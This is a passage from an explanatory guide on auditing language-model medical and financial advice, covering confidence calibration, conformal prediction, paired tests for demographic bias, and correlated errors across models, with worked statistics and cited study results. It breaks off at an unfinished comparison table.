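The relabelling in the example is the simplest form of recalibration, which uses questions with reference answers to convert raw scores into observed accuracy. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve instead of a separate value for each bin, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. Neither can move a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one, so they barely change the AUROC. The auditor should check the result on questions not used in the fitting. Small bins also give rough estimates. If 30 of the 60 answers in a bin are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 63%.

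Recalibration is still worth doing, because it shows when to withhold an answer. Under the scoring rule used earlier, in which τ reflects the cost of errors, the expected score of an answer with calibrated confidence c is

c(1 − τ) − (1 − c)τ = c − τ

and it makes sense to give the answer only if c is above τ. With τ at 0.8, as in the earlier example, an auditor who took the raw scores in the table at face value would let the 60 answers marked 90% through, at an average loss of 0.3 each. After recalibration, none of them passes. This avoids the loss, but it also withholds 30 right answers that a more discriminating score might have saved.

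### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. The common "split" version works as follows:

1. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, such as 10%.
2. For each of n questions with reference answers, calculate the score s = 1 − p, where p is the share of samples that give the reference answer.
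3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new question, return every answer whose own value of 1 − p is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 questions and α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every answer that appears in at least 15% of the samples, which in the drug example means 500 mg and 250 mg. The set will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time.

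The guarantee can hold even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but it requires the new questions and the calibration questions to be exchangeable, which means roughly that both are random draws from the same pool. It also treats the reference answers as correct.

Self-consistent errors make conformal prediction less useful without violating its guarantee. If the model never gives the reference answer on 12 of the 99 questions, those 12 questions all score 1, and the threshold is also 1. The set must then include every conceivable answer, which is useless to a patient. If this happens on only five questions, the threshold can stay below 1, but the right answer will be missing from the set on about 5% of new questions. The guarantee allows these misses but doesn't identify the questions where they occur.

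The guarantee is also an average over all questions. Suppose 90% of questions concern common diseases and 10% concern rare ones. The sets contain the right answer 95% of the time for common diseases and 45% of the time for rare ones, so the overall rate is 90%, as promised. If a specialist clinic then uses the system and half its questions concern rare diseases, the rate falls to 70%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed.

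If only the mix of questions changes and the auditor knows how, they can restore the guarantee by reweighting the calibration set, for example by giving rare diseases more weight. A new guideline or tax rule changes which answers are right, so the auditor needs new reference answers. The same applies to recalibrated scores. A new version of the model invalidates both the guarantee and the recalibrated scores.

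### How the scores perform on self-consistent errors

Tan and colleagues tested four kinds of score on the errors they had defined. They used two sets of short factual questions, SciQ (science) and TriviaQA, and four models, all since superseded. For each model they built two test sets, one in which every wrong answer was a self-consistent error and one in which every wrong answer was an inconsistent error. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right answers, so that their results could be compared.

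The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| True-or-false judgement | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Every score did worse on self-consistent errors, for all four models and both datasets. Semantic entropy fails here almost by definition, since the researchers selected errors on which every sample agreed. The declines in the other scores are more informative, because a self-consistent error didn't have to have a high token probability or be classified as correct by a probe. The probes kept the most predictive value, but they need access to the model's internals and labelled answers.

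This problem grows with model size, because the larger models described earlier made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones. Suppose a small model makes 100 inconsistent errors and 20 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 30 inconsistent and 20 self-consistent. If the AUROC for each kind stays at the values in the table, the overall AUROC of semantic entropy falls from 0.81 to 0.71. An auditor who validated the score on the small model would overestimate how well it works on the large one.

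Tan and colleagues also looked for a signal outside the model. On the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. They therefore fed the first model's answer into a second model, trained another probe on the second model's hidden state, and combined the two:

score = (1 − λ) × own probe + λ × second model's probe

The weight λ was chosen on separate validation data. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, adding the second probe raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. When both probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, the gain was between 0.01 and 0.08 in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

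A larger second model helped more. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.836 or 0.845 with a 3-billion-parameter second model, and to 0.879 with Llama 3.1 70B. Llama's probe alone scored 0.874, so nearly all the useful information came from the second model. The 9.6% overlap may be low partly because Llama 3.1 70B is much larger and makes fewer errors. Two models of similar ability could share more errors, as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did in the Vanguard study.

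### Later results

More recent models still make errors that semantic entropy misses, including on financial questions. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY (2026) drew ten samples per question for most of their seven datasets. Among wrong answers, the share whose samples were all grouped as having the same meaning ranged from 39% on deliberately ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts. For GPT-5.4, since superseded, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.51 on questions about finance and law and 0.49 on the summaries.

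The 99% figure may overstate how many of these errors were self-consistent. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and two summaries that differ only in one amount or date can have nearly identical embeddings. On the same summaries, a version of entropy that retains small differences between answers reached 0.75 for GPT-5.4 but only 0.47 for GPT-4.1 mini. For financial advice, it is safer to extract the amounts, dates and names from each sample and compare them exactly.

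Token probabilities helped when all the samples fell into one group, but not reliably. Wrong answers typically had lower confidence than right ones on six of the seven datasets, but 21% to 56% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, had higher confidence than the median right answer. No score was best in every case, and Pawar and colleagues recommend choosing both the score and its threshold on data that represent the intended use. Althoubi's results also suggest that confidence scores are of limited use, since confidence-weighted votes did no better than plain ones.

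Comparing models has given somewhat better results, even without access to their internals. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measured how much a model's answers differed in meaning from those of other models. On short factual questions, a score based only on disagreement among the model's own samples had an AUROC of 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (both since superseded). Using the cross-model measure raised these to 0.70 and 0.58. The benefit was clearest where a model's own samples agreed most, and smaller on tasks with many valid answers. Hamidieh and colleagues note that models with similar training data may agree on the same error. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a related measure, the improbability of one model's answer under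 a second model.

High consistency may be a warning sign in medicine. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models that applied a concept more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark performance. This is an association between models, and it concerns consistency across prompts rather than repeated samples, so it doesn't mean that an individual answer is more likely to be wrong when the samples agree.

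### Confidence in medical consultations

Patients rarely describe everything relevant in their first message. Ren and colleagues built a benchmark around this problem from 583 cases in three medical datasets. They revealed each case in six stages, from a single exchange or sentence to the full record, and asked for a diagnosis at each stage. They compared 27 confidence scores on Llama 3.1 and the 11 that don't need a model's internals on GPT-4.1. (Both models have since been superseded.)

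The best confidence score depended on the data. For Llama 3.1, stated confidence had the highest AUROC of the existing methods on simulated consultations, at 0.67. On exam cases, a token-based score reached 0.77, while stated confidence reached only 0.64.

On the simulated consultations, GPT-4.1's average stated confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy across the six stages, but its confidence scores had an AUROC of only 0.68. Average confidence and accuracy both rose as the model received more information, which was of limited help in telling which diagnoses were wrong.

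Agreement between samples is an especially unreliable sign of correctness when a condition is rare. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient who has so far mentioned only a fever. The samples ought to differ, because influenza, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but almost all of them give influenza because it is so common in the training data. The researchers don't measure this effect, and their main results don't separate rare diseases from common ones.

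They also developed a method, MedConf, that retrieves medical literature on the proposed diagnosis, lists the expected symptoms, and marks each one as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has said. The model then bases its confidence on that list. MedConf's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.80 and exceeded the best existing score in all six combinations of model and dataset. In one test, removing the retrieved literature lowered the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.67, so much of the gain came from outside knowledge.

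In a further test with virtual patients, the system kept asking questions until its confidence passed a threshold:

| Score | Average number of utterances | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 5.2 | 24% |
| Agreement | 18.0 | 30% |
| Stated confidence | 25.0 | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |

A system that relies on average token probability stops too early, though a higher threshold would presumably make it continue longer. Even the best methods led to a wrong diagnosis in almost two-thirds of cases.

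Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested missing information differently, by giving five models 500 medical exam questions, first in their original form and then with the correct option replaced by "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table shows three of the models, all since replaced by newer ones. A confident error is a wrong answer with a stated confidence of about 80% or more.

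| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Confident errors | Confident errors, right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 0.04 | 3% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 0.12 | 18% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 0.49 | 50% | 76% |

On the original questions, GPT-5 was well calibrated and gave high confidence to only about a fifth of its errors, while Mistral 7B gave high confidence to nearly all of its own. When the correct option was removed, GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69%, but it still chose one of the wrong options 81% of the time.

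This experiment has limited relevance to incomplete patient histories because the researchers removed an answer option but kept the clinical details. A model that has correctly worked out the missing answer has no reason to call the information insufficient. In another part of the study, the researchers added warnings that details might be missing, and confidence hardly changed. But no details were missing, so steady confidence was not necessarily a mistake.

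Fazla and colleagues ran a cleaner version of this test with medical images, in which the replacement option was "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell sharply, while uncertainty barely changed. However, the models' uncertainty on the original question helped predict which questions they would get wrong after the change. An auditor could therefore use a confidence score to choose which answers to test further, even if the score is too unreliable to justify approving them.

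### Checking calibration within topics and groups

Calibration errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence in each of 200 answers, half about common conditions and half about rare ones. If 90 of the answers about common conditions and 70 of those about rare ones are right, overall accuracy is 80% and the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But the model's confidence is ten points too low for common conditions and ten points too high for rare ones, where patients have fewer other ways to spot a mistake.

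Differences between topics can be much larger than this, as Qwen3-8B's error rates on different medical exams showed. Fazla and colleagues found that calibration and discrimination both varied between types of medical image and were worst where the models were least accurate. A score that works well on average may therefore fail on the topics where users need it most.

The same applies to groups of people. Suppose a financial assistant gives advice only when its confidence is at least 80%. Employees and the self-employed see the same assurance, but the advice is right 85% of the time for employees and only 75% of the time for the self-employed.

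An auditor can recalibrate confidence scores and set conformal prediction thresholds separately for each topic or group, but this requires many reference answers. If accuracy is around 80%, estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about 60 answers, and to within five points about 250. With 20 topics, even the rougher estimate needs 1,200 answers, all in the confidence range the auditor wants to check. It makes sense to start with the answers that pass the threshold, since those are the ones users will see, and with the topics where an error would do the most harm.

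## Testing whether advice changes with who is asking

An auditor can test for one kind of unequal treatment by giving a model the same case twice, with one detail about the person changed, and checking whether the advice changes. Unlike a comparison of the model's accuracy between groups, which requires many reference answers, this paired test requires none.

This kind of bias is easy to miss without that comparison. As in the earlier example of a man and a woman with identical finances, each answer may be defensible on its own, and more samples may just repeat it.

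### Building the pairs

1. Write a case that states every fact that ought to affect the advice, such as age, income, debts and willingness to take risks.
2. Make two versions that differ in one personal detail, for example "I am a man" and "I am a woman".
3. Draw several samples of each version, each in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
4. Extract the recommendation from each sample, ideally without knowing which version it came from, and average the results for each version. For yes-or-no advice, the average is the share of samples that say yes.
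5. Subtract one average from the other, and repeat the process for many different cases.

Adding a neutral version that leaves the detail out shows which group's advice departs from the model's default. It also helps to add sham pairs, each made of two separate sets of samples from the same version, because the differences between those sets show how much the results vary by chance.

Some of the cases should be close calls. If a patient so clearly needs a scan that the model always recommends one, raising the patient's income can't make the recommendation more frequent.

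### Telling a difference from noise

Suppose an auditor tests 50 cases and finds that the model recommends putting 3 percentage points more of men's savings in equities (company shares), on average. The difference varies from case to case, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The 95% interval for the average difference is

d ± t × s/√n

where d is the average difference, s is its standard deviation across cases, n is the number of cases, and t is about 2.01 for 50 cases. That gives 3 ± 2.8, or about 0.2 to 5.8 points. The model probably does recommend more equities for men, but the gap could be trivial or almost twice the estimate.

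Without pairing, the same amount of data would give a much less precise estimate. If recommendations vary between clients with a standard deviation of 20 points, comparing 50 men with 50 unrelated women gives an interval of about 8 points either side of the estimated difference.

The standard deviation s has two sources:

s² = u² + 2σ²/m

Here u is how much the true effect of the detail varies between cases, σ is the standard deviation of the samples within one version, and m is the number of samples per version. Repeated sampling is useful because it measures σ, although it can't show whether an answer is right. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT Sloan and Stanford, put each request to GPT-5.2 (since superseded) five times. The recommended equity share had a median standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points.

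The table uses that figure for σ and assumes that u is 9 points:

| Cases | Samples per version | Total answers | 95% interval for a 3-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 | −0.7 to 6.7 |
| 50 | 5 | 500 | 0.2 to 5.8 |
| 50 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.4 to 5.6 |
| 200 | 5 | 2,000 | 1.6 to 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2.2 to 3.8 |

Going from 5 samples to 20 barely narrows the interval, because more samples don't reduce the variation between cases. Spreading the same 2,000 answers over 200 cases halves the interval. An auditor who only wants the average gap, and has plenty of cases, should draw one sample of each version. But good cases take time to write and check, and with single samples the auditor can't separate noise from real variation between cases or tell which clients the gap affects. To establish a 3-point difference for one client, the auditor would need about 36 samples of each version.

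An average can also hide unequal treatment. If being a woman raises the recommended equity share by 10 points in half the cases and lowers it by 10 in the other half, the average difference is zero, even though the recommendation changes in every case. The auditor should therefore measure the size of the differences, ignoring direction, and compare it with the size in the sham pairs. With five samples per version and a σ of 6.5, chance alone would produce differences averaging about 3.3 points in size.

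### Testing many details at once

Audits usually test several details, which makes false alarms likely. If an auditor runs independent tests at the 5% level on 20 details that have no effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

There are two common corrections. Bonferroni's divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th of K with 5% × k/K. It accepts the last one that falls within its limit and all those before it. This keeps the expected proportion of false alarms among the accepted findings to about 5%. Suppose five tests give these results:

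| Detail changed | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Income | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Sex | 0.028 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Ethnicity | 0.039 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Education | 0.300 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Only insurance passes the Bonferroni test, while the first four pass Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg makes sense for a first search, and Bonferroni is safer when a single false accusation would have serious consequences. Neither correction adjusts the estimated size of the gaps. The largest of 32 gaps is probably an overestimate, because chance helped make it the largest, so the auditor should measure it again on new cases.

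### Changing the patient

Omar, Soffer and colleagues published one of the largest medical tests of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the Mount Sinai hospital group's own account, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds, and collected over 1.7 million outputs. That is about six outputs per model for each version, covering triage, testing, treatment and mental health. The precision of the average differences between patient groups depends more on the number of cases than on the number of outputs.

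The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and no further testing more often for those described as low-income. *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary from the University of California, San Francisco, adds that the models were more likely to send patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) reports that mental health referrals for some groups were six to seven times as frequent as they should have been, and that the main differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Changing the prompt reduced the bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, one of the nine models tested. All nine have since been superseded.

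A smaller study by some of the same researchers found a similar pattern. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 100 cases, each in a neutral version and 33 others. They asked four questions about each version and got 136,000 answers, one for each combination of model, case, version and question. The clearest differences were in mental health referrals. Describing a patient as low-income multiplied the odds of a referral by 1.49 compared with the neutral version. If the neutral rate were 20%, the low-income rate would be 27%. The researchers used only one wording for each question, so they couldn't tell whether the gap would persist with different wording.

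Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, relied more heavily on repetition. They tested three Chinese models, Qwen-turbo, Ernie-lite-8k and Baichuan2-turbo, all since superseded. Each of 19 cases came in 32 versions, one for every combination of sex, ethnic category, education level, income level and health insurance status, with two options for each. The researchers ran each version 25 times on each model, producing 45,600 responses. Because the design includes every combination, each response counts towards all five comparisons.

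The models recommended sending uninsured patients to another facility 4.5 percentage points more often than insured ones. The gaps for ethnic minorities and low-income patients were only 1.1 and 0.8 points, but all three gaps were statistically significant. The two small gaps deserve some caution because the tests treated all the responses as independent instead of pairing them by case, and 25 runs of one prompt usually contain much less information than 25 independent responses. The insurance gap is much more convincing because it was significant in 16 of the 19 cases, although most of it came from Qwen. The ethnic gap showed no consistent pattern across cases.

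The 25 runs were most useful for examining individual cases. In one, experts considered an anxiety or panic attack the most likely diagnosis. Qwen included it among its top three diagnoses in 98.3% of responses when the patient had only a primary school education, but in 30.8% when the patient had been to university. There were about 400 responses for each education level, so chance can't explain the difference. Across all three models, changing the patient's background significantly altered the rank of the experts' preferred diagnosis in 11 of the 19 cases, but no group consistently did worse. Comparing only average differences could have missed most of these changes.

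A model's bias can disadvantage groups that are usually favored. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of about 190 real emergency cases, combining two sexes with six racial categories. Models assigned each version a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. GPT-4o mini rated Native Hawaiian women as more urgent than White men, with averages of 2.38 and 3.05. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the gap from two-thirds of a level to about a fifth. The researchers suggest that safety training may have caused the preference, but they didn't test this.

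### Changing the client

In finance, a model may give different advice because it fills in missing facts differently. Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, collected 31,734 responses from GPT-4o (since superseded) to requests from invented Indian clients. The requests were identical apart from details such as gender, caste, education and age. GPT-4o had to give advice and also estimate the client's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after following it. The table shows the total of the three, in rupees, for the part of the study that didn't mention caste or district:

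| | Women | Men | Men's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice, mean | 165,400 | 264,700 | 60% |
| Before advice, median | 25,000 | 27,000 | 8% |
| After advice, mean | 263,600 | 386,900 | 47% |
| After advice, median | 100,000 | 120,000 | 20% |

The 60% gap is real but not typical, because a minority of profiles with very large sums dominate the means. GPT-4o assigned 70-year-olds an average initial wealth of about 699,000 rupees, compared with 14,000 for 25-year-olds. For a typical pair, the difference was small before the advice and grew afterwards.

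When Mahajan added the client's home district to the prompts, the mean pre-advice gender gap fell from 60% to 2.5%. Mahajan concludes that GPT-4o relies more on gender when it has no geographic information. But age may explain part of the drop. Each district had 30 prompts, one for each combination of gender (two), employment category (three) and education level (five), so every client in this part was the same age. The main comparison included clients as old as 70, among whom the gender gap was especially large.

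Adding caste didn't remove the gender gap, and it revealed a gap between castes. GPT-4o projected that clients from the Scheduled Castes, an official category of historically disadvantaged groups, would end up with 114,000 rupees less on average than those in the General category. Clients with no stated caste received about the same estimates as the General category, so the Scheduled Castes label lowered estimates relative to the default. Mahajan could see this only because the study included a version that didn't mention caste.

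In Mahajan's study, answers to men and women had an average text similarity of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mahajan takes this as evidence that the answers differ substantially. But Mahajan drew one response per profile, so there were no sham pairs to show how similar two answers to the same client would have been. According to a second model that compared the answers, women received more advice about saving and community support, and men more about investing and business. But counts of topic keywords showed little difference.

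The prompts didn't state how much money the person had, so these results don't show how GPT-4o would have advised a man and a woman with the same amount. Foltyn and Olsson (2026) come closer to answering that in *The Worth of a “Wo”*. They changed only the word "man" to "woman" in prompts to 33 models from five vendors. On average, the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into equity funds. Giving the models more information about the investor reduced the gap but didn't eliminate it.

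Choukhmane and colleagues used prompts from real people. They asked 1,000 US adults to write requests for financial advice and kept 952 respondents after quality checks. To test for gender bias, they took the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Then they estimated two effects on the recommended share of diversified equity funds:

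- A female label lowered it by 0.54 points, whoever had written the prompt (95% interval 0.25 to 0.83).
- A prompt written by a woman lowered it by 0.96 points, whichever label it carried.

About a third of the total gap therefore came from how GPT-5.2 responded to the label, which is the only part a paired test measures. The rest came from what people wrote. Men mentioned stocks and investment strategies more often, while women more often mentioned debt and safe places to keep cash.

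For one person, this effect is small. On savings of $100,000, a gap of 0.54 points means $540 less in equities. If equities return four percentage points a year more than safer assets, that costs about $22 a year. The gap is also much smaller than the 6.5-point variation between repeated answers, so no user could notice it. With a standard deviation of 10 points across cases, an audit would need about 1,300 cases to distinguish an estimate of 0.54 from zero. The gap could still matter to a company that advises millions of people.

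### Names, jobs and other proxies

People rarely begin a request with "I am a woman", but a model may infer the user's gender from other details. A test with explicit labels will miss any bias that depends on such inferences. Choukhmane and colleagues found almost no effect of race labels, and note that a developer's safeguards would detect a statement like "I am Black". Names and dialect might have a different effect.

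Salinas, Haim and Nyarko varied the names in 42 prompt templates in a 2024 audit. According to SmarterArticles' *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026), the advice was least favourable for names associated with Black women. An auditor who copies this method needs several names per group, because a name may also suggest age, religion or social class. With only one name per group, the auditor can't tell whether the group or one of these other associations caused a difference in the advice.

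Differences in advice between occupations are even harder to interpret. *Implicit bias in LLMs* (Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav, 2024) describes 2,400 conversations with GPT-4 (since superseded) that began by stating the client's occupation but not their gender. *Is Chat-GPT's Financial Advice (Unintentionally) Gender Biased?* (Etgar and Oestreicher-Singer) reports that clients in stereotypically female occupations received less risky advice in simpler, more patronising language. Differences in pay or job security could justify some of the caution, but hardly the tone. An auditor can isolate the effect of implied gender by stating the same income, job security and pension for clients in stereotypically male and female occupations.

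### Justified and unjustified differences

Some personal details should change the advice. Valproate, an epilepsy drug, can seriously harm a fetus, so a doctor may prescribe it to a man but avoid it for a woman who could become pregnant. A model that recommends it equally to both would give dangerous advice but pass a paired test that treats any difference in advice as bias.

The relevant measure is the gap between the observed difference and the expected one. If a firm's policy is to recommend 20 points less in equities to clients aged 60 than to clients aged 40, and a model recommends 28 points less, the unexplained difference is 8 points. The expected difference should come from a guideline, a rule or a panel of experts. The auditor should write it down before seeing the model's answers, because it is easy to invent a justification afterwards. Lee and colleagues set the expected difference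 at zero because the triage guidelines contain no explicit rules based on sex or race, though they acknowledge that sex can sometimes be clinically relevant.

A detail about the client often affects the advice only because it is correlated with something else. For example, a model may recommend fewer equities to women because women are, on average, less willing to take financial risks. That average is a weak reason to give a particular woman different advice, and no reason at all once she has stated her own attitude to risk. The auditor can test this explanation by adding the same stated attitude to risk to both versions. If the gap disappears, the model was using gender as a substitute for attitude to risk, and the remedy may be to have it ask the client. Any gap that remains must have another cause.

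In the medical results, lack of insurance might justify a cheaper test or help finding insurance, but it's harder to see why it would justify referring an emergency patient elsewhere. Liu and colleagues interpret those referrals as a possible refusal to treat, reflecting financial pressures in Chinese hospitals. Homelessness might justify asking about mental health more often, but UCSF notes that the differences in the *Nature Medicine* study didn't match what doctors would recommend.

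An unjustified difference in advice doesn't show which patient received the wrong advice. If a model recommends more scans for rich patients, it may be recommending unnecessary scans to them, failing to recommend necessary ones to poor patients, or both. Telling these possibilities apart requires a reference answer for the case.

### Interpreting null results

A paired test that finds no significant difference may mean that the model treats people equally or that the test was too small. The interval helps to distinguish the two. Choukhmane and colleagues report three effects of labels that were not significant, in percentage points:

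| Label and outcome | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black rather than White, equity share | +0.03 | −0.32 to +0.38 |
| Asian rather than White, equity share | −0.16 | −0.51 to +0.19 |
| Female rather than male, saving rate | −1.76 | −5.0 to +1.5 |

The first result makes an effect as large as the 0.54-point gender gap unlikely. The second does so only barely, and the third is compatible with advice to save 5 points less. An auditor can avoid this ambiguity by deciding beforehand how large a difference would matter, and concluding that the model treats the groups alike only if the interval contains no difference that large.

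Lee and colleagues found no significant differences by sex or race for o3-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. The o3-mini result is fairly reassuring because the averages for all 12 groups differed by at most 0.07 of a triage level. A later study of ChatGPT Health also found no significant differences by race or gender. Liu and colleagues found no significant differences in scan recommendations, but the *Nature Medicine* study did. The two studies used different models and cases, so neither refutes the other.

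Published studies probably exaggerate how common bias is, because researchers are less likely to publish null results. In their review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) report that 22 of 24 studies identified bias, and they give this warning about that count. The count also conflicts with their table, which describes at least four of the 24 studies as finding little or no bias.

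### Tilts that affect everyone

A paired test can't detect a bias that is the same for everyone. Suppose the right equity share for a client is R, the model adds b points for all clients, and it adds another g points for men. Then

difference = (R + b + g) − (R + b) = g

The test compares the advice given to different groups, so a bias b that they share cancels out. For example, a model that recommends an equity allocation 15 percentage points too high to both men and women will pass.

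Choukhmane and colleagues found several such biases by comparing GPT-5.2's advice with an economic model of lifetime saving and spending. In simulations, people who followed the advice spent too little in retirement and cut their spending sharply after losing a job, even when they had enough savings to avoid it. About 31% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, which suggests GPT-5.2 used round numbers instead of fitting the advice to each person.

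A model may also favour particular products. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) warns that such a preference could concentrate money in a few companies and inflate their prices, and notes that most earlier research on bias had focused on gender and race. The auditor can adapt the paired test by changing the product instead of the client. If two invented funds have the same fees, holdings and risks, swapping their brand names shouldn't change which one the model recommends. The auditor can find a general tendency to recommend too many scans or too much risk only by comparing the advice with an outside standard.

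## Checking answers against other models and outside sources

To find an error or bias that a model repeats in all its answers, an auditor can ask a second model the same question, have a model judge the first model's answer, or check the answer against an outside source, such as a calculator, tax table, drug-interaction database or current guideline. Outside sources are the most independent of the three, but they take more work to set up.

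### How often models share errors

A second model helps only where it doesn't make the same mistake as the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models, mostly using answers published on two leaderboards. For each pair, they took the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched.

On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if each had picked a wrong option at random. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, pairs that were both wrong matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

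More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In the regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both missed, compared with about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate. Having the same developer raised this rate by only 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. So using models from two companies doesn't guarantee independent errors, and the overlap may be even greater among today's models.

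Shared misconceptions don't fully explain why models agree on wrong answers. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and sometimes the answer key is wrong. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined the answers of 37 older models to over 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. For six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. When many models all give the same answer and it contradicts the reference answer, it makes sense to recheck the reference answer first.

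Models' forecasting errors show a similar overlap. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro (all since superseded) for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

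Part of this correlation is unavoidable. If two well-informed forecasters both give an unlikely event a 10% chance and it happens, both have an error of −0.9, although they share no misconception. The human figures also come from earlier research, so they may not be comparable. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is clearer evidence of a shared fault. Someone who consulted all three would have received forecasts that were, on average, biased in the same direction.

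### The effective number of independent checkers

Suppose n checkers have the same error variance, σ², and the errors of every pair have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

A smaller number of independent checkers would give the same variance:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula used earlier for repeated samples from one model also applies here. Five models with a correlation of 0.75 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.75), or 1.25 independent models. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, or about 1.33.

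In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (since superseded). The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions, and about 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong. Nine independent models would almost never have been unanimously wrong. However, the reference answer to each question was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

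Larger panels don't solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models had only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on similar tasks. Choosing the members carefully was more useful. They started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of the top six with models ranked 15th or lower. The strongest models had largely duplicated each other, so these replacements made the panel's errors more diverse and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

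Adding a model from a different family helps more than trying a new prompt on the same model. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, the average error correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. The 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but together they still did better than any single combination.

The effective number is only a rough guide because it treats all checkers as equally accurate and equally correlated, and it depends on what counts as an error. Li and colleagues also measured how closely the 32 models matched the spread of human opinion and how varied their deviations from it were. By these measures, the same panels were equivalent to between 2.3 and 6.5 people.

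### Why estimates of overlap differ

These results seem to conflict with the overlap of only 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found between the self-consistent errors of two models. But the studies measured different things:

| Study | Measure | Models | Answer format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
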